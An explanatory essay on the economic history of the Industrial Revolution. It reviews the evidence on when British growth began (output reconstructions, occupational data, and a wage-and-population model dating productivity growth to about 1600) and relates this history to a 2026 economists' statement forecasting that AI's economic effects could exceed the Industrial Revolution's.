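# The Onset of the Industrial Revolution and What It Implies for the Economic Effects of AI

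## What the Industrial Revolution was and why it is compared with AI

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift to machines, factories and coal power, which historians usually date from about 1760 to 1850. Economists care about it mainly because income per person (a country's total output divided by its population) then began to grow and kept growing, first in Britain and then in continental Europe and the United States. Before that, it had barely grown over the long run in almost any society. Economists call lasting growth in income per person of about 1% a year or more modern economic growth.

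Some economists and AI executives now use the Industrial Revolution to gauge how artificial intelligence may affect the economy. The comparison is rough because historians still disagree about when its growth began and what caused it.

### Britain in 1600 and in 1870

Around 1600 Britain was a poor, mostly rural country on the edge of Europe. About 64% of men in England and Wales worked in farming in 1601, according to estimates from wills, probate inventories (lists of a dead person's goods) and parish registers in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024). A famine in 1597–98 killed 1–2% of the population. By 1851 only 28% of men worked in farming, and England had not had a major famine for two and a half centuries.

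*When did England and Wales industrialise?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) reports that some 30% of men made physical goods or worked in building in 1601, and 43% did in 1701. That share then stayed nearly flat until 1900, so industry did not simply take in the men who left the land during the factory age. After 1750 the kind of work changed, as machines in water-powered and then steam-powered factories replaced hand tools in cottages and workshops.

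Energy use changed more than anything else. In an essay for VoxEU, the historian E. A. Wrigley estimates that in the first decade of the 1600s people and draught animals supplied about half the energy used in England and Wales, firewood about 28% and coal about 19%. He puts coal's share at 92% in the 1850s, by which time total energy use had grown more than twentyfold.

According to Davenport (2024), in *The first urban society*, London had perhaps 180,000 people in 1600, about 5% of the English population, and no other English town was nearly as large. Manchester still had fewer than 10,000 people in 1700. In the eighteenth century, towns near shallow coal deposits, such as Manchester, Leeds, Sheffield and Birmingham, grew fastest because coal was heavy and costly to move. By 1851, Britain had become the first country where more than half the people lived in towns.

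Income grew more slowly than these changes might suggest. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) estimates that British income per person was about the same in the 1640s as in the 1450s. It then grew by 0.88% a year until the 1690s, 0.34% a year until the 1830s and 1.11% a year until the 1860s. At those rates, income per person was about three and a half times as high in the 1860s as in the 1640s. Population also grew, so total output rose about thirteenfold.

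### The main inventions

The best-known inventions came in three industries: cotton, iron and steam power.

| Year | Inventor | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1709 | Abraham Darby | Smelts iron with coke, made from coal, in place of charcoal, made from wood |
| 1712 | Thomas Newcomen | Builds a steam engine that pumps water out of a mine |
| about 1764 | James Hargreaves | Builds the spinning jenny, on which one person spins several threads at once |
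| 1769 | Richard Arkwright | Patents the water frame, which spins strong cotton thread by water power |
| 1769 | James Watt | Patents the separate condenser, which cuts a steam engine's coal use by more than half |
| 1775 | John Wilkinson | Bores engine cylinders accurately enough for Watt's design |
| 1779 | Samuel Crompton | Combines the jenny and the water frame in the spinning mule |
| 1781 | James Watt | Patents gearing that lets a steam engine turn a wheel, and so drive factory machines |
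| 1784 | Henry Cort | Patents puddling, a way of making wrought iron with coal |
| 1785 | Edmund Cartwright | Patents a power loom, which takes decades to come into wide use |
| 1830 | George Stephenson and others | Open the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, with steam locomotives |

These inventions depended on one another. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Industrial Revolution* (2018) describes how coal mines needed steam engines to pump out water, the engines needed accurately bored cylinders, the boring machines needed iron parts, and iron had become plentiful because coke had replaced charcoal. Before Newcomen's engine of 1712, people could burn coal for heat, but nearly all motion came from muscle, wind or water. The engine turned heat into motion, so coal could, in principle, do mechanical work too.

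### Five terms

Arguments about this history turn on a few measurements and ideas that are easy to mix up.

*Income per person* is total output divided by population. If a country's output and population both double, its economy is larger but the average person is no richer.

*Real wages* are wages measured by what they buy. If a labourer's daily pay and all prices rise by a fifth, the real wage does not change. Real wages and income per person can diverge for long periods. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, finds that English income per person rose between 1270 and 1870 while the daily real wage showed no trend, mostly because people worked more days in the year.

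*Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is the output growth left over after counting the growth of labour, capital and land. For Britain from the 1690s to the 1830s, Broadberry and Zhai weight the growth of each input by its share of production costs: 40% for labour (the number of workers and the days each worked) and 20% each for education, fixed capital and farmland. The weighted inputs grew by 0.78% a year and output by 1.08%, which leaves about 0.3% for TFP. TFP includes everything the inputs don't account for, such as new machines, better organisation, new markets and measurement errors.

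In a *Malthusian economy*, named after Thomas Malthus, an English economist of the period, land is fixed, so population growth pulls wages back down after each gain. The economist Steinsson describes how England fitted this pattern for centuries. Wages rose when population fell between 1300 and 1450, then fell as population recovered. By 1630, England's labour supply and wages were roughly what they had been in 1300.

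*Structural change* is a change in what production depends on. Ironmaking is the clearest example. Wrigley points out that smelting Britain's mid-nineteenth-century iron output with charcoal would have required covering the whole country with trees. Ironmasters who used coke needed mines instead of forests, so land no longer limited how much iron they could make.

### What small growth rates add up to

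The number of years a steadily growing quantity takes to double is about 70 divided by its annual growth rate in per cent. Income that grows by 0.1% a year takes about 700 years to double, so nobody would notice the change in a lifetime. At 1% it doubles in 70 years. At 2%, roughly the pace of the United States over the past century and a half, it takes 35 years, and most people live to see their country become twice as rich. At 20% it takes less than 4 years, and output grows about sixfold in a decade. Some economists' models of AI allow for "explosive growth" of 20 to 30% a year.

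Early industrial Britain grew slowly on this scale. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimate in *English Economic Growth* that income per person grew 0.20% a year from 1270 to 1700 and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870, which cut its doubling time from about 350 years to about 145. That was a large change, but the average rate after 1700 was still less than half the pace that counts as modern economic growth. Wrigley's description of output doubling every half-century or less in this era sounds faster because it refers to total output, which also grew with the population.

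### When growth began, why it began and why it lasted

Asking what caused the Industrial Revolution raises at least three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

Estimates of when growth began differ widely. Steinsson and two co-authors find that productivity in England started to grow around 1600, while Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, puts the jump within about 50 years of 1800.

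Knowing when growth began can only help narrow down why it began. Some economists credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown, but if growth started around 1600, that revolution came too late to have caused it. We still couldn't tell from the date which earlier change was responsible. Religion, property rights and overseas trade were all changing in the century before 1600, and Steinsson names all three as possible causes.

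Wrigley complains that historians have concentrated on how growth began and neglected why it continued when all earlier experience suggested it would stop. Steinsson uses the word "efflorescences" for earlier spells of growth, such as those of ancient Greece and Rome, that lasted a few hundred years and then faded.

China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had many of the techniques that people associate with industrial Britain. Broadberry and Zhai note that coke smelting was widespread there in the eleventh century, and that Chinese spinners later ran their machines from a central power source. The region around the capital, Kaifeng, had more than twice Britain's income per person. TFP grew by about 0.13% a year from the 980s to the 1120s. That figure is uncertain, because Broadberry and Zhai had to assume that China's capital stock grew in step with output, but it fits the record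 of inventions. Improved water control and a quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, fed a population that grew by 0.87% a year, faster than output, so income per person fell slightly. After the 1120s TFP growth in China was close to zero or negative for five centuries, so on these estimates Song China's inventions did not lead to an escape from the Malthusian economy.

The Dutch got further. Income per person in Holland, the richest Dutch province, grew by 0.87% a year from the 1540s to the 1620s, enough to double it in eighty years. Almost all of that growth came from TFP, through ships on which crews could gut and salt herring at sea, cheap cargo vessels with wide hulls, windmills that drained farmland, and better finance for trade. Over the next forty years income per person fell by about 0.9% a year, and from the middle of the seventeenth century British and French trade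 restrictions hurt Dutch merchants. Britain's growth from the 1640s to the 1690s was almost exactly as fast as Holland's had been, so an observer in 1700 would have had little reason to expect it to last.

Adam Smith and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the age, did not expect an industrial revolution. They argued that growth had to end because land was limited, and food, cloth, timber and even metals, which were smelted with wood, all came from land. Wrigley thinks they were right about every economy they knew. In his account, Britain escaped this limit because it ran increasingly on coal, which stores the sunlight of millions of years, while earlier economies depended on what plants captured each year. Broadberry adds that Britain had already stopped losing its earlier gains in income. Income per person rose after the Black Death of the 1340s and stayed on a plateau when population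 recovered, instead of sinking to its old level. The two explanations are compatible, though coal better explains why growth could continue through the nineteenth century, and the plateau is better evidence about the centuries before it.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement on AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it in *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They see risks, including large-scale job losses, as well as possible gains in living standards. They call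 on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare now and to steer AI so that it complements people.

Every forecast in the text uses "may" or "could", as The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* points out, and the signatories propose no specific policy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, describes the statement as a call for better ways to see what is coming, from people who admit they cannot see it yet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and did not sign, was bolder in April 2026, saying that human-level AI would amount to "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed".

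Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and objections had begun. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution at Stanford wrote that he was glad no policymaker had decided to "steer" the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a signatory, replied in effect that AI is different because its developers aim to build machines that displace people from meaningful work.

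Only part of this can be tested against history. Whether AI becomes radically more powerful by 2036 depends on AI research, and the history of the steam engine provides no evidence about that. The claim about size can be tested once it is clear what "the Industrial Revolution" refers to. Broadberry and Zhai's growth rates imply that British income per person rose by only about 60% between 1760 and 1850. An economy growing by 2.3% a year would match that in twenty years, and rich countries have often grown that fast. Matching the rise from the 1640s to the 1860s in twenty years would take growth of more than 6% a year, which only a few fast-developing countries have sustained for that long. Most people who make the comparison probably mean something larger still, the change from almost no growth to sustained growth.

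Speed is easier to check. Korinek says in the Stanford release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies "decades to adapt", and economic historians have measured how long each took to raise productivity. They also have evidence on what happened to the wages and jobs of people who lived through these changes, which bears on both the signatories' fears and their hopes. Even Cochrane's remark rests on a historical premise that can be checked, and the premise is doubtful. In 1775 Parliament passed a special Act extending James Watt's patent to 1800, which gave Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton control of the best steam engine in Britain.

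## Dating growth from records of output and occupations

No British government published estimates of national output before the Second World War. Historians reconstruct figures for earlier centuries from records kept for other purposes, such as running an estate, collecting a tax or settling a dead farmer's affairs. The records have gaps, and the date when growth seems to begin depends partly on how historians fill them.

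### How historians rebuild national output

The longest reconstruction of output covers England from 1270 to 1700 and Great Britain from 1700 to 1870. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, explains that he and his co-authors estimated output in farming, industry and services separately and then combined the estimates.

For crops, they multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield per acre. For livestock, they multiplied the number of animals by the share that were producing and by the yield of each producing animal. Up to 1492 these numbers come from manorial accounts, which estate managers drew up for their lords. From 1553 they come from probate inventories, and from 1720 from farmers' own account books. To fill the gap between 1492 and 1553, they used the periods on either side to estimate how much farm produce people bought at given prices and incomes, then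 applied that relationship to the surviving prices and wages from those years.

Estimates of industrial output before 1700 rely on scattered sources: customs records for exports of wool and cloth, tax receipts for tin, and a list of blast furnaces with their years of operation for iron. Services are the hardest to measure. The team had data on shipping tonnage and government revenue, but assumed that housing and domestic service grew in step with population, which rules out any change in output per person in those two activities.

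Output series come in different units, such as tons of iron and yards of cloth, so each needs a weight before they can be added together. The usual weight is the industry's share of value added, which is sales minus purchased materials. Broadberry and his co-authors started from a detailed table of the economy in 1841 and worked backwards, recalculating the weights at intervals of about fifty years.

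### Why the take-off disappeared

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the first full reconstruction of this kind in *British Economic Growth 1688–1959* (1962). They found that growth in output per person rose sharply after 1785, to more than three times its average rate earlier in the century. This matched the "take-off" that the economist Walt Rostow had described two years earlier as a stage every industrializing country passes through.

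Evidence for the break began to weaken with Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982). Harley built new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates showed. The main reason was that those estimates gave too much weight to cotton, whose output rose about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200%.

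A simplified case shows how much estimated growth depends on the weight given to cotton, even when the production figures stay the same. Suppose that cotton output grew 23-fold between 1770 and 1815 while all other industrial output doubled, and set total industrial output in 1770 at 100. If cotton made up 2% of the total in 1770, output in 1815 is 2 × 23 plus 98 × 2, or 242, which is growth of about 2.0% a year. If cotton made up 6%, output in 1815 is 326, or growth of 2.7% a year. At 12%, it is 452, or 3.4% a year.

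Historians have disagreed this much about cotton's weight. David MacPherson, a contemporary writer, put cotton at just under 2% of industrial output in 1783, excluding building, food and drink. The German economist Walther Hoffmann, whose 1955 index was the standard one before Deane and Cole, assumed that industries for which he had no data grew at the average rate of the rest. This in effect doubled cotton's weight from 6% to 12%.

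Falling prices add another difficulty, because cotton's share of value added depends on which year's prices the historian uses. Deane and Cole appear to have used weights from 1801 for their textile index. By 1841, Harley notes, cotton made up three quarters of that index but only about 40% of the value added in textiles. The index therefore exaggerates how fast textiles grew after the Napoleonic Wars. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) writes that Deane and Cole also used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real ones.

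Nicholas Crafts had independently reached similar conclusions and extended them to the whole economy in a 1985 book. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, compares Crafts's estimates with Deane and Cole's. Output per person rises by 87% between 1760 and 1831 in Deane and Cole's estimates, but by only 29% in Crafts's.

The estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century stayed the same, so lower estimates of earlier growth implied that Britain had started out richer. On Crafts's figures, national output in 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had estimated, and output per person was already more than three quarters of its 1831 level. Britain must therefore have gained much of its lead over its neighbours before the famous inventions.

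### What happened outside the famous industries

The disagreement is mostly about poorly measured parts of the economy. *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (Temin 1997) compares three estimates of productivity growth from 1780 to 1860. The table gives each sector's contribution in percentage points a year.

| Sector | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
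| Woollen and worsted cloth | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Canals and railways | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shipping | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Farming | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Everything else | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Deirdre McCloskey made the earliest of the three estimates. She calculated productivity gains for the well-known industries and for farming, took the total from Deane and Cole, and assigned the remainder to everything else. Crafts kept the industry figures but used his own lower total, so the whole 0.48-point difference fell on the row for everything else. Harley changed some industry figures too, but 0.53 of the 0.64 points between his total and McCloskey's are in that row.

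These numbers are weak evidence that brewers, potters and shopkeepers made no progress. The leftover row is small because it is calculated by subtracting the other rows from a small total, so any error in the total causes an equal error in that row.

Temin therefore looked for independent evidence in trade. A country that had improved only its cotton and iron industries should have specialised in them and imported its other manufactures. But Britain exported linen, cutlery, soap, earthenware and hats. Manufactures other than cotton, wool and iron made up 44% of its manufactured exports in the mid-1790s and still 36% in the mid-1850s. Crafts and Harley replied with a model of the British economy and its trade in which a fast-growing population on limited farmland has to import food and pay for it with many kinds of manufactures, even if only a few industries have improved. Britain's varied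 exports are therefore consistent with either narrow or widespread progress.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson attacked the whole approach in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992). They pointed out that the indices left out glass, pottery, metalworking, distilling and chemicals, all of which had changed a great deal. Much innovation happened in small firms that kept few records. Crafts had assumed that many services grew no faster than industry, even though transport, finance and the law were transformed in this period. Berg and Hudson also thought the real change lay in the growing use of women's and children's labour and in the specialisation of whole regions, neither of which shows up in national totals. Harley's method illustrates the problem with women's work, since he counted each woman as half a worker when dividing textile workers between cotton and wool.

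The objection is strongest as a warning that the growth estimates are imprecise. Leaving out small workshops distorts a growth rate only if the workshops grew at a different pace from the industries in the index, and nobody knows whether they did. The series that Broadberry and his co-authors published in 2015 covers more industries and measures some services directly. Crafts reports that it broadly confirms slow growth, and that growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century was slightly slower than he and Harley had estimated. But the series assumes how fast housing and domestic service grew, so it only partly answers Berg and Hudson.

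The one substantial revision to the earlier estimates comes from new occupational data, which show that more men already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than those estimates assumed. Fewer men therefore moved into industry afterwards, and output per industrial worker must have grown faster. Crafts (2014), in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, accepts this revision but argues that the rest of the slow-growth account holds. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, again describes a gradual acceleration and rejects the idea of a take-off.

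### Output per person since 1270

If the eighteenth century began from a high level, growth must have happened earlier. In the Broadberry series, output per person was flat from 1270 until the Black Death. It rose after the plague, then stayed flat from about 1400 to 1650, before growing again while population stagnated. After 1700 growth slowed but hardly ever reversed. Broadberry concludes that the Industrial Revolution had less to do with growing faster than with avoiding years in which the economy shrank.

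Gregory Clark thinks that most of the rise before 1800 never happened. The series depends on farm output growing fourfold between 1270 and 1870, and Clark (2018), in *Growth or stagnation*, ran four checks on that figure:

- whether the harvest of 1300, at the size Broadberry's team estimated, would have given the whole labour force enough work;
- whether a farm worker produced more in a year than a worker earned, since otherwise no farmer would have hired one;
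- whether the relative output of an acre of ploughland and an acre of pasture was believable;
- whether people in the Middle Ages could have worked a much shorter year than later workers did.

Clark found that farm output in the Middle Ages must have been much higher than the series implies. His alternative index, which fits the evidence on wages, rents and labour supply, shows much less growth from 1270 to 1800.

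Broadberry's team replied that Clark starts from the daily wages of adult men and assumes that the number of days worked each year stayed the same. The dispute is mainly about that assumption. If a labourer earned the same real daily wage in 1300 and 1800 but worked 150 days in 1300 and 300 in 1800, his yearly income would have doubled, whereas Clark's assumption would imply no change. Evidence on the medieval working year is poor, and even for the Industrial Revolution Crafts calls estimates of hours worked "not very reliable".

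In *Before the Dawn*, Clark and McComb try to avoid this problem by looking at living standards more directly. They find that medieval workers ate a lot of meat and dairy, that employers who fed their workers gave them expensive meals, and that medieval heights and housing were not significantly worse than in 1800. This is better evidence against the Broadberry series than daily wages are, because it doesn't depend on a count of working days.

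### Who left farming, and when

Occupational records provide a check that doesn't depend on estimates of the value of output. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi estimate that the share of workers in farming was stable through the sixteenth century and began a long, large fall around 1600. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, cite this result to support their own start date of 1600, which they infer from wages and population. Wallis and his co-authors also find that output per worker began to rise around 1600 in farming, industry and services, but this finding is a less independent check because they took the output figures from the Broadberry series.

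The Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Social Structure, which has collected occupations from parish and probate records, finds the same early shift. *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley, 2019) reports the group's estimates that the share of men working in farming fell from about two thirds around 1600 to about 40% by the middle of the eighteenth century, while the share in manufacturing rose from about a fifth to about 40%. Shaw-Taylor's estimate for manufacturing in 1601 is higher, at about 30%, partly because it includes building, but in both sets of figures the shift came before the factories.

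Between 1600 and 1750 the English population grew by some 40% while the number of men in farming fell by about 10%. If people ate as much as before and imported little food, each farm worker must have produced about 55% more. That is hard to reconcile with the view that English farming stagnated, unless farm workers were already very productive in 1300 and much less so in 1600.

A move out of farming doesn't always mean that people are getting richer. Harley points to the toymakers of the Black Forest, a region with too many people for its land, where families took up craft work to buy food from elsewhere. He doubts that population pressure explains the move out of farming in England as a whole. England's population barely grew between 1650 and 1750, while output per person rose by about 60%. As people's incomes rise, they spend a smaller share on food and more on manufactured goods.

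A shift of workers out of farming does not guarantee that growth will last. Wrigley observes that only about 40% of the Dutch labour force worked in farming by the 1670s. England took decades longer to reach that share, but its growth continued while Dutch growth faded.

The occupational counts also have a large gap. The Cambridge figures cover only men, so they leave out hand spinning, one of the most common kinds of women's work before the factories.

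### When north-west Europe pulled ahead

Around 1300, Britain and the Netherlands were much poorer than Italy and Spain. Broadberry estimates that British income per person was then about $800 a year in 1990 prices, twice bare subsistence, and had reached about $3,000 by the mid-nineteenth century. He identifies two turning points. After the Black Death of 1348, incomes rose in both Italy and north-western Europe, but only Britain and the Netherlands kept the gains when population recovered. After about 1500, when ships began to sail directly to Asia and the Americas, the Dutch and later the British went further ahead.

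Historians agree much less about China. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi delta, China's richest region, kept pace with the richest parts of Europe until about 1800. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used the share of people living in towns to date western Europe's lead over other regions to about 1500. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018), Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated output per person for China as a whole and found that it had fallen behind Italy by 1300. By 1750, they found, the gap with Europe's leaders was so wide that even the Yangzi delta was behind.

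It now looks more likely than not that England was richer than China before 1800, but the century in which it took the lead is uncertain. To compare countries, researchers convert all incomes into 1990 dollars and then work backwards with estimated growth rates. An error of only 0.1 percentage points a year in the growth rate changes the estimate of a country's income three centuries earlier by about a third. England's medieval income is also disputed. If Clark and McComb are right that medieval England was about as well off as England in 1800, then England either already led China in the Middle Ages or took the lead because China became poorer.

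### Why the measures give different dates

Crafts brings together growth rates from the revised data, in per cent a year:

| Period | Total output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 2.06 |

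Growth in total output sped up around 1780, close to Deane and Cole's date, but 70 to 80% of the growth from then until 1830 came from an increase in total hours worked, mainly because more people were working. Output per hour did not grow by 1% a year until after 1830, and steam power had added very little to it before then.

Output per person gives an earlier date because it can rise without new technology. When population falls or stagnates, each person has more land and equipment to work with. That happened after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century, and Broadberry finds that output per person grew faster in both periods than in the first half of the nineteenth century. The economist Simon Kuznets therefore reserved the term "modern economic growth" for economies in which population and output per person rise together. By that definition, Britain's growth after 1700 was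 more novel than its growth in the 1650s, though slower.

Occupations changed first because fewer farmers could feed the country, which freed other people to weave, forge and trade. For more than a century they did this work mostly by hand. Machines later let industry produce far more without employing a much larger share of the workforce. They also made its products cheaper. By the late 1820s, the price of a standard piece of printing calico, relative to other goods, was about a fifth of what it had been in the early 1780s. As a result, industry's share of national income in money terms grew more slowly after 1700 than the share of services, even though the volume of goods industry made multiplied.

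## Dating growth from wages and population

Wages and population are among the best-recorded figures for pre-industrial England, and economists can use them to estimate productivity without adding up the output of every farm and workshop. Bouscasse and colleagues do this for each decade from 1250 to 1870. In their preferred estimates, total factor productivity (TFP) did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by about 5% a decade after that.

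### Reading productivity from wages

The method starts with a simple Malthusian economy that makes everything from land and labour. Each extra worker has less land to work with and adds less to output than the one before. Employers who compete for workers pay roughly what the last worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour. In logarithms, the resulting link between population and wages is a straight line:

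w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the real daily wage, a is productivity, l is the amount of labour and φ is a constant. The slope α measures the importance of land as the percentage by which output rises when land rises by 1%. In this simple economy, it is also the percentage by which wages fall when labour rises by 1%. Once we know α, we can calculate productivity in each decade from wages and population.

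If α is 0.70, a 50% increase in population would by itself cut real wages by about a quarter. If real wages stayed the same despite that increase, productivity must have risen by about a third.

The wage figures are Clark's and cover unskilled building workers. Bouscasse and colleagues chose builders because they were freer to change employers than medieval villeins, who owed labour to a lord. The population figures from 1540 onward come from Wrigley and his co-authors, and those for earlier centuries come from manorial records and from pennies that villagers paid as a local levy.

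### What the Black Death shows about land

Estimating α requires a change in population that wages and productivity did not cause. The plague that reached England in 1348 is the best candidate, since it killed about a third of the population within a few years. Bouscasse and colleagues divide the change in log wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in log population and get 0.70. They skip the 1350s because the 1351 Statute of Labourers capped wages at their pre-plague level and may have held them down for a while.

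With a slope of 0.70, halving the population raises wages by about 62% (2^0.70 ≈ 1.62), even with no improvement in production methods.

England's population halved and then recovered between 1300 and 1630, and wages ended where they had started. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which would be impossible without productivity growth.

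### The date and its uncertainty

To date the change, Bouscasse and colleagues separate productivity into temporary ups and downs, such as those from bad harvests, and a lasting part that drifts at some average rate. They let that rate change once between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810, a date they fixed in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution. Then, for each decade, they calculate the probability that the first change came in that decade.

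In the simple version, with only land and labour, the probability of a break peaks at 1600 and stays high for the next two decades. The probability that the break came before 1640, just ahead of the English Civil War, is 59%, and the probability that it came before 1680 is 73%. This leaves a 27% chance that growth began around the time of the Glorious Revolution of 1688 or later, so the simple version is fairly weak evidence against explanations that start with the Revolution.

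The fuller model adds capital, outbreaks of plague and the effect of incomes on population growth. It uses the population records better because it can separate real deaths from errors in the counts. Every variant that Bouscasse and colleagues report strongly favours 1600 as the date of the break. This precision depends on the extra assumptions being right, and a model that allows only one early change will give a single date even if growth sped up gradually. When they moved the break to other dates between 1550 and 1760, the estimated path of productivity hardly changed, so the path is better established than the exact decade.

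Their three main versions give these average growth rates, in per cent a decade, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| Version | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | From about 1810 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| Capital and population response added | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| Importance of land also allowed to fall after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

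Adding capital lowers the estimates because some of the rise in wages then comes from workers having more equipment and better-drained fields.

The zero in the first column is an average, and the preferred range extends up to 1% a decade, which would have raised productivity by about 40% over 350 years. The economist Michael Kremer used world population figures to argue for very slow growth throughout history. Those figures imply growth of about 0.4% a decade from 1200 to 1500, which is compatible with the English evidence. The English evidence does rule out growth close to the 2% a decade that followed, even though that is only 0.2% a year.

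### Why land mattered less after 1760

The estimated start of productivity growth, 1600, barely changes from one version to the next, but the estimated growth rate for the nineteenth century falls from 16% a decade to 5%. This drop comes entirely from letting the importance of land change. Over sixty years, the higher rate would multiply productivity by about 2.4 and the lower one by about 1.3.

In the fuller model, the importance of land before 1760 is 0.54, which is the effect of land alone. This is consistent with the 0.70 measured from the Black Death, which also includes an effect from capital. When population grows, owners of capital add equipment only as long as it is profitable, so capital per worker falls and wages fall further.

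Bouscasse and colleagues use rents to estimate how the importance of land changed after 1760. In a competitive economy, landowners receive a share of output equal to the importance of land, so if that had stayed at 0.54, rents would have grown as fast as total output. Labour and capital grew greatly, but rents rose only modestly. From this they infer that the importance of land had dropped to 0.29 by 1860. Like Wrigley, they attribute the drop to the switch to coal, and above all to steam power.

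Land's importance fell from 0.54 to 0.29, which weakened the link between population and wages. If capital per worker stays constant, doubling the population lowers wages by about 31% at the old value and about 18% at the new one. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. To keep wages level with constant capital per worker, productivity would have had to rise by about 90% at the old value but only about 40% at the new one. Wages actually rose, so a model that keeps land's importance at 0.54 implies very fast productivity growth.

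The falling importance of land also raised wages more directly, as the importance of labour rose from 0.23 to 0.36 and that of capital from 0.23 to 0.35. Workers paid their marginal product receive labour's share of output, so this change alone would raise wages by more than half if output stayed the same.

Once these weights change, economists can no longer measure productivity as a single multiplier on the inputs. Bouscasse and colleagues instead compare what a decade's inputs would produce using that decade's methods and using the previous decade's. They do the same with the previous decade's inputs and average the two results.

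The split between productivity and structural change is partly a matter of definition. A simpler model would count the switch to coal as productivity growth, and the extra output would be the same. The cause of the fall in land's importance is less certain than the fall itself. The model treats English land as the only land there is, so food imports would hold down rents much as coal would. Crafts found that steam added very little to output per hour before 1830, which makes it doubtful that steam engines explain the early part of the decline.

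### Whether wages matched what workers produced

Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, objects that competitive markets are a "VERY strong assumption" for this period. Many farmers were copyholders, who held land on customary terms, and villages farmed open fields and shared commons. Robinson also cites women's wages after the Black Death as a sign that the labour market was not very competitive.

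Bouscasse and colleagues reply that underpayment would not matter if it stayed constant. If employers always paid workers four fifths of what they produced, only the constant φ would change. If underpayment slowly disappeared, wages would rise without any gain in productivity, and the method would wrongly measure the rise as productivity growth. They expect this error to be small because the change was probably slow.

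That reply is stronger for the date than for the growth rate. Suppose that employers paid 80% of the marginal product in 1600 and all of it by 1800. That change alone would raise wages by 25% over twenty decades, adding roughly 1% a decade to measured productivity growth, about half the preferred estimate for the period. It would produce a false start in 1600 only if underpayment began shrinking then, rather than when serfdom collapsed after the Black Death.

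The rise in labour's importance is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, estimate that workers received more than 80% of total income in the late sixteenth century, less than 60% during early industrialization, and 65% later. The model's values for labour's importance, 0.23 and then 0.36, are far lower, and they rise over a period when Humphries and Weisdorf mostly find a lower share than before. Bouscasse and colleagues note that an input's importance can differ from its share of income when land and labour are poor substitutes. On one published estimate of how easily farmers can substitute between the two, Bouscasse and colleagues' slope of 0.70 would mean a land share of 0.46. But their analysis of rents after 1760 uses a formula in which importance and income share are equal, so the figure of 0.29, and the cut from 16% to 5% that depends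 on it, are less secure than the date of 1600.

### How many days people worked

Bouscasse and colleagues first assume that labour grew at the same rate as population. If people also worked more days per year, labour grew faster than population.

Surviving accounts seldom record how many days a labourer worked, and most historians have assumed about 250 days a year in every century. Humphries and Weisdorf estimated the number indirectly from 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year between 1260 and 1850. Because these men usually received board and lodging as well as cash, Humphries and Weisdorf added the cost of a standard basket of food, drink, clothing, fuel and rent, then divided the total by the daily wage of the time. If a year's service was worth 600 pence and a day's labour paid 4 pence, they would infer a working year of 150 days.

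The calculation assumes that men could move between yearly and daily work, so that both paid about the same over a year. It gives a working year of under 150 days in the Middle Ages and well over 300 in the Industrial Revolution. The few direct records roughly agree, with figures as low as 165 days in the Middle Ages and as high as 330 in the early industrial period. An earlier study by Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf introduced this approach but found only modest changes.

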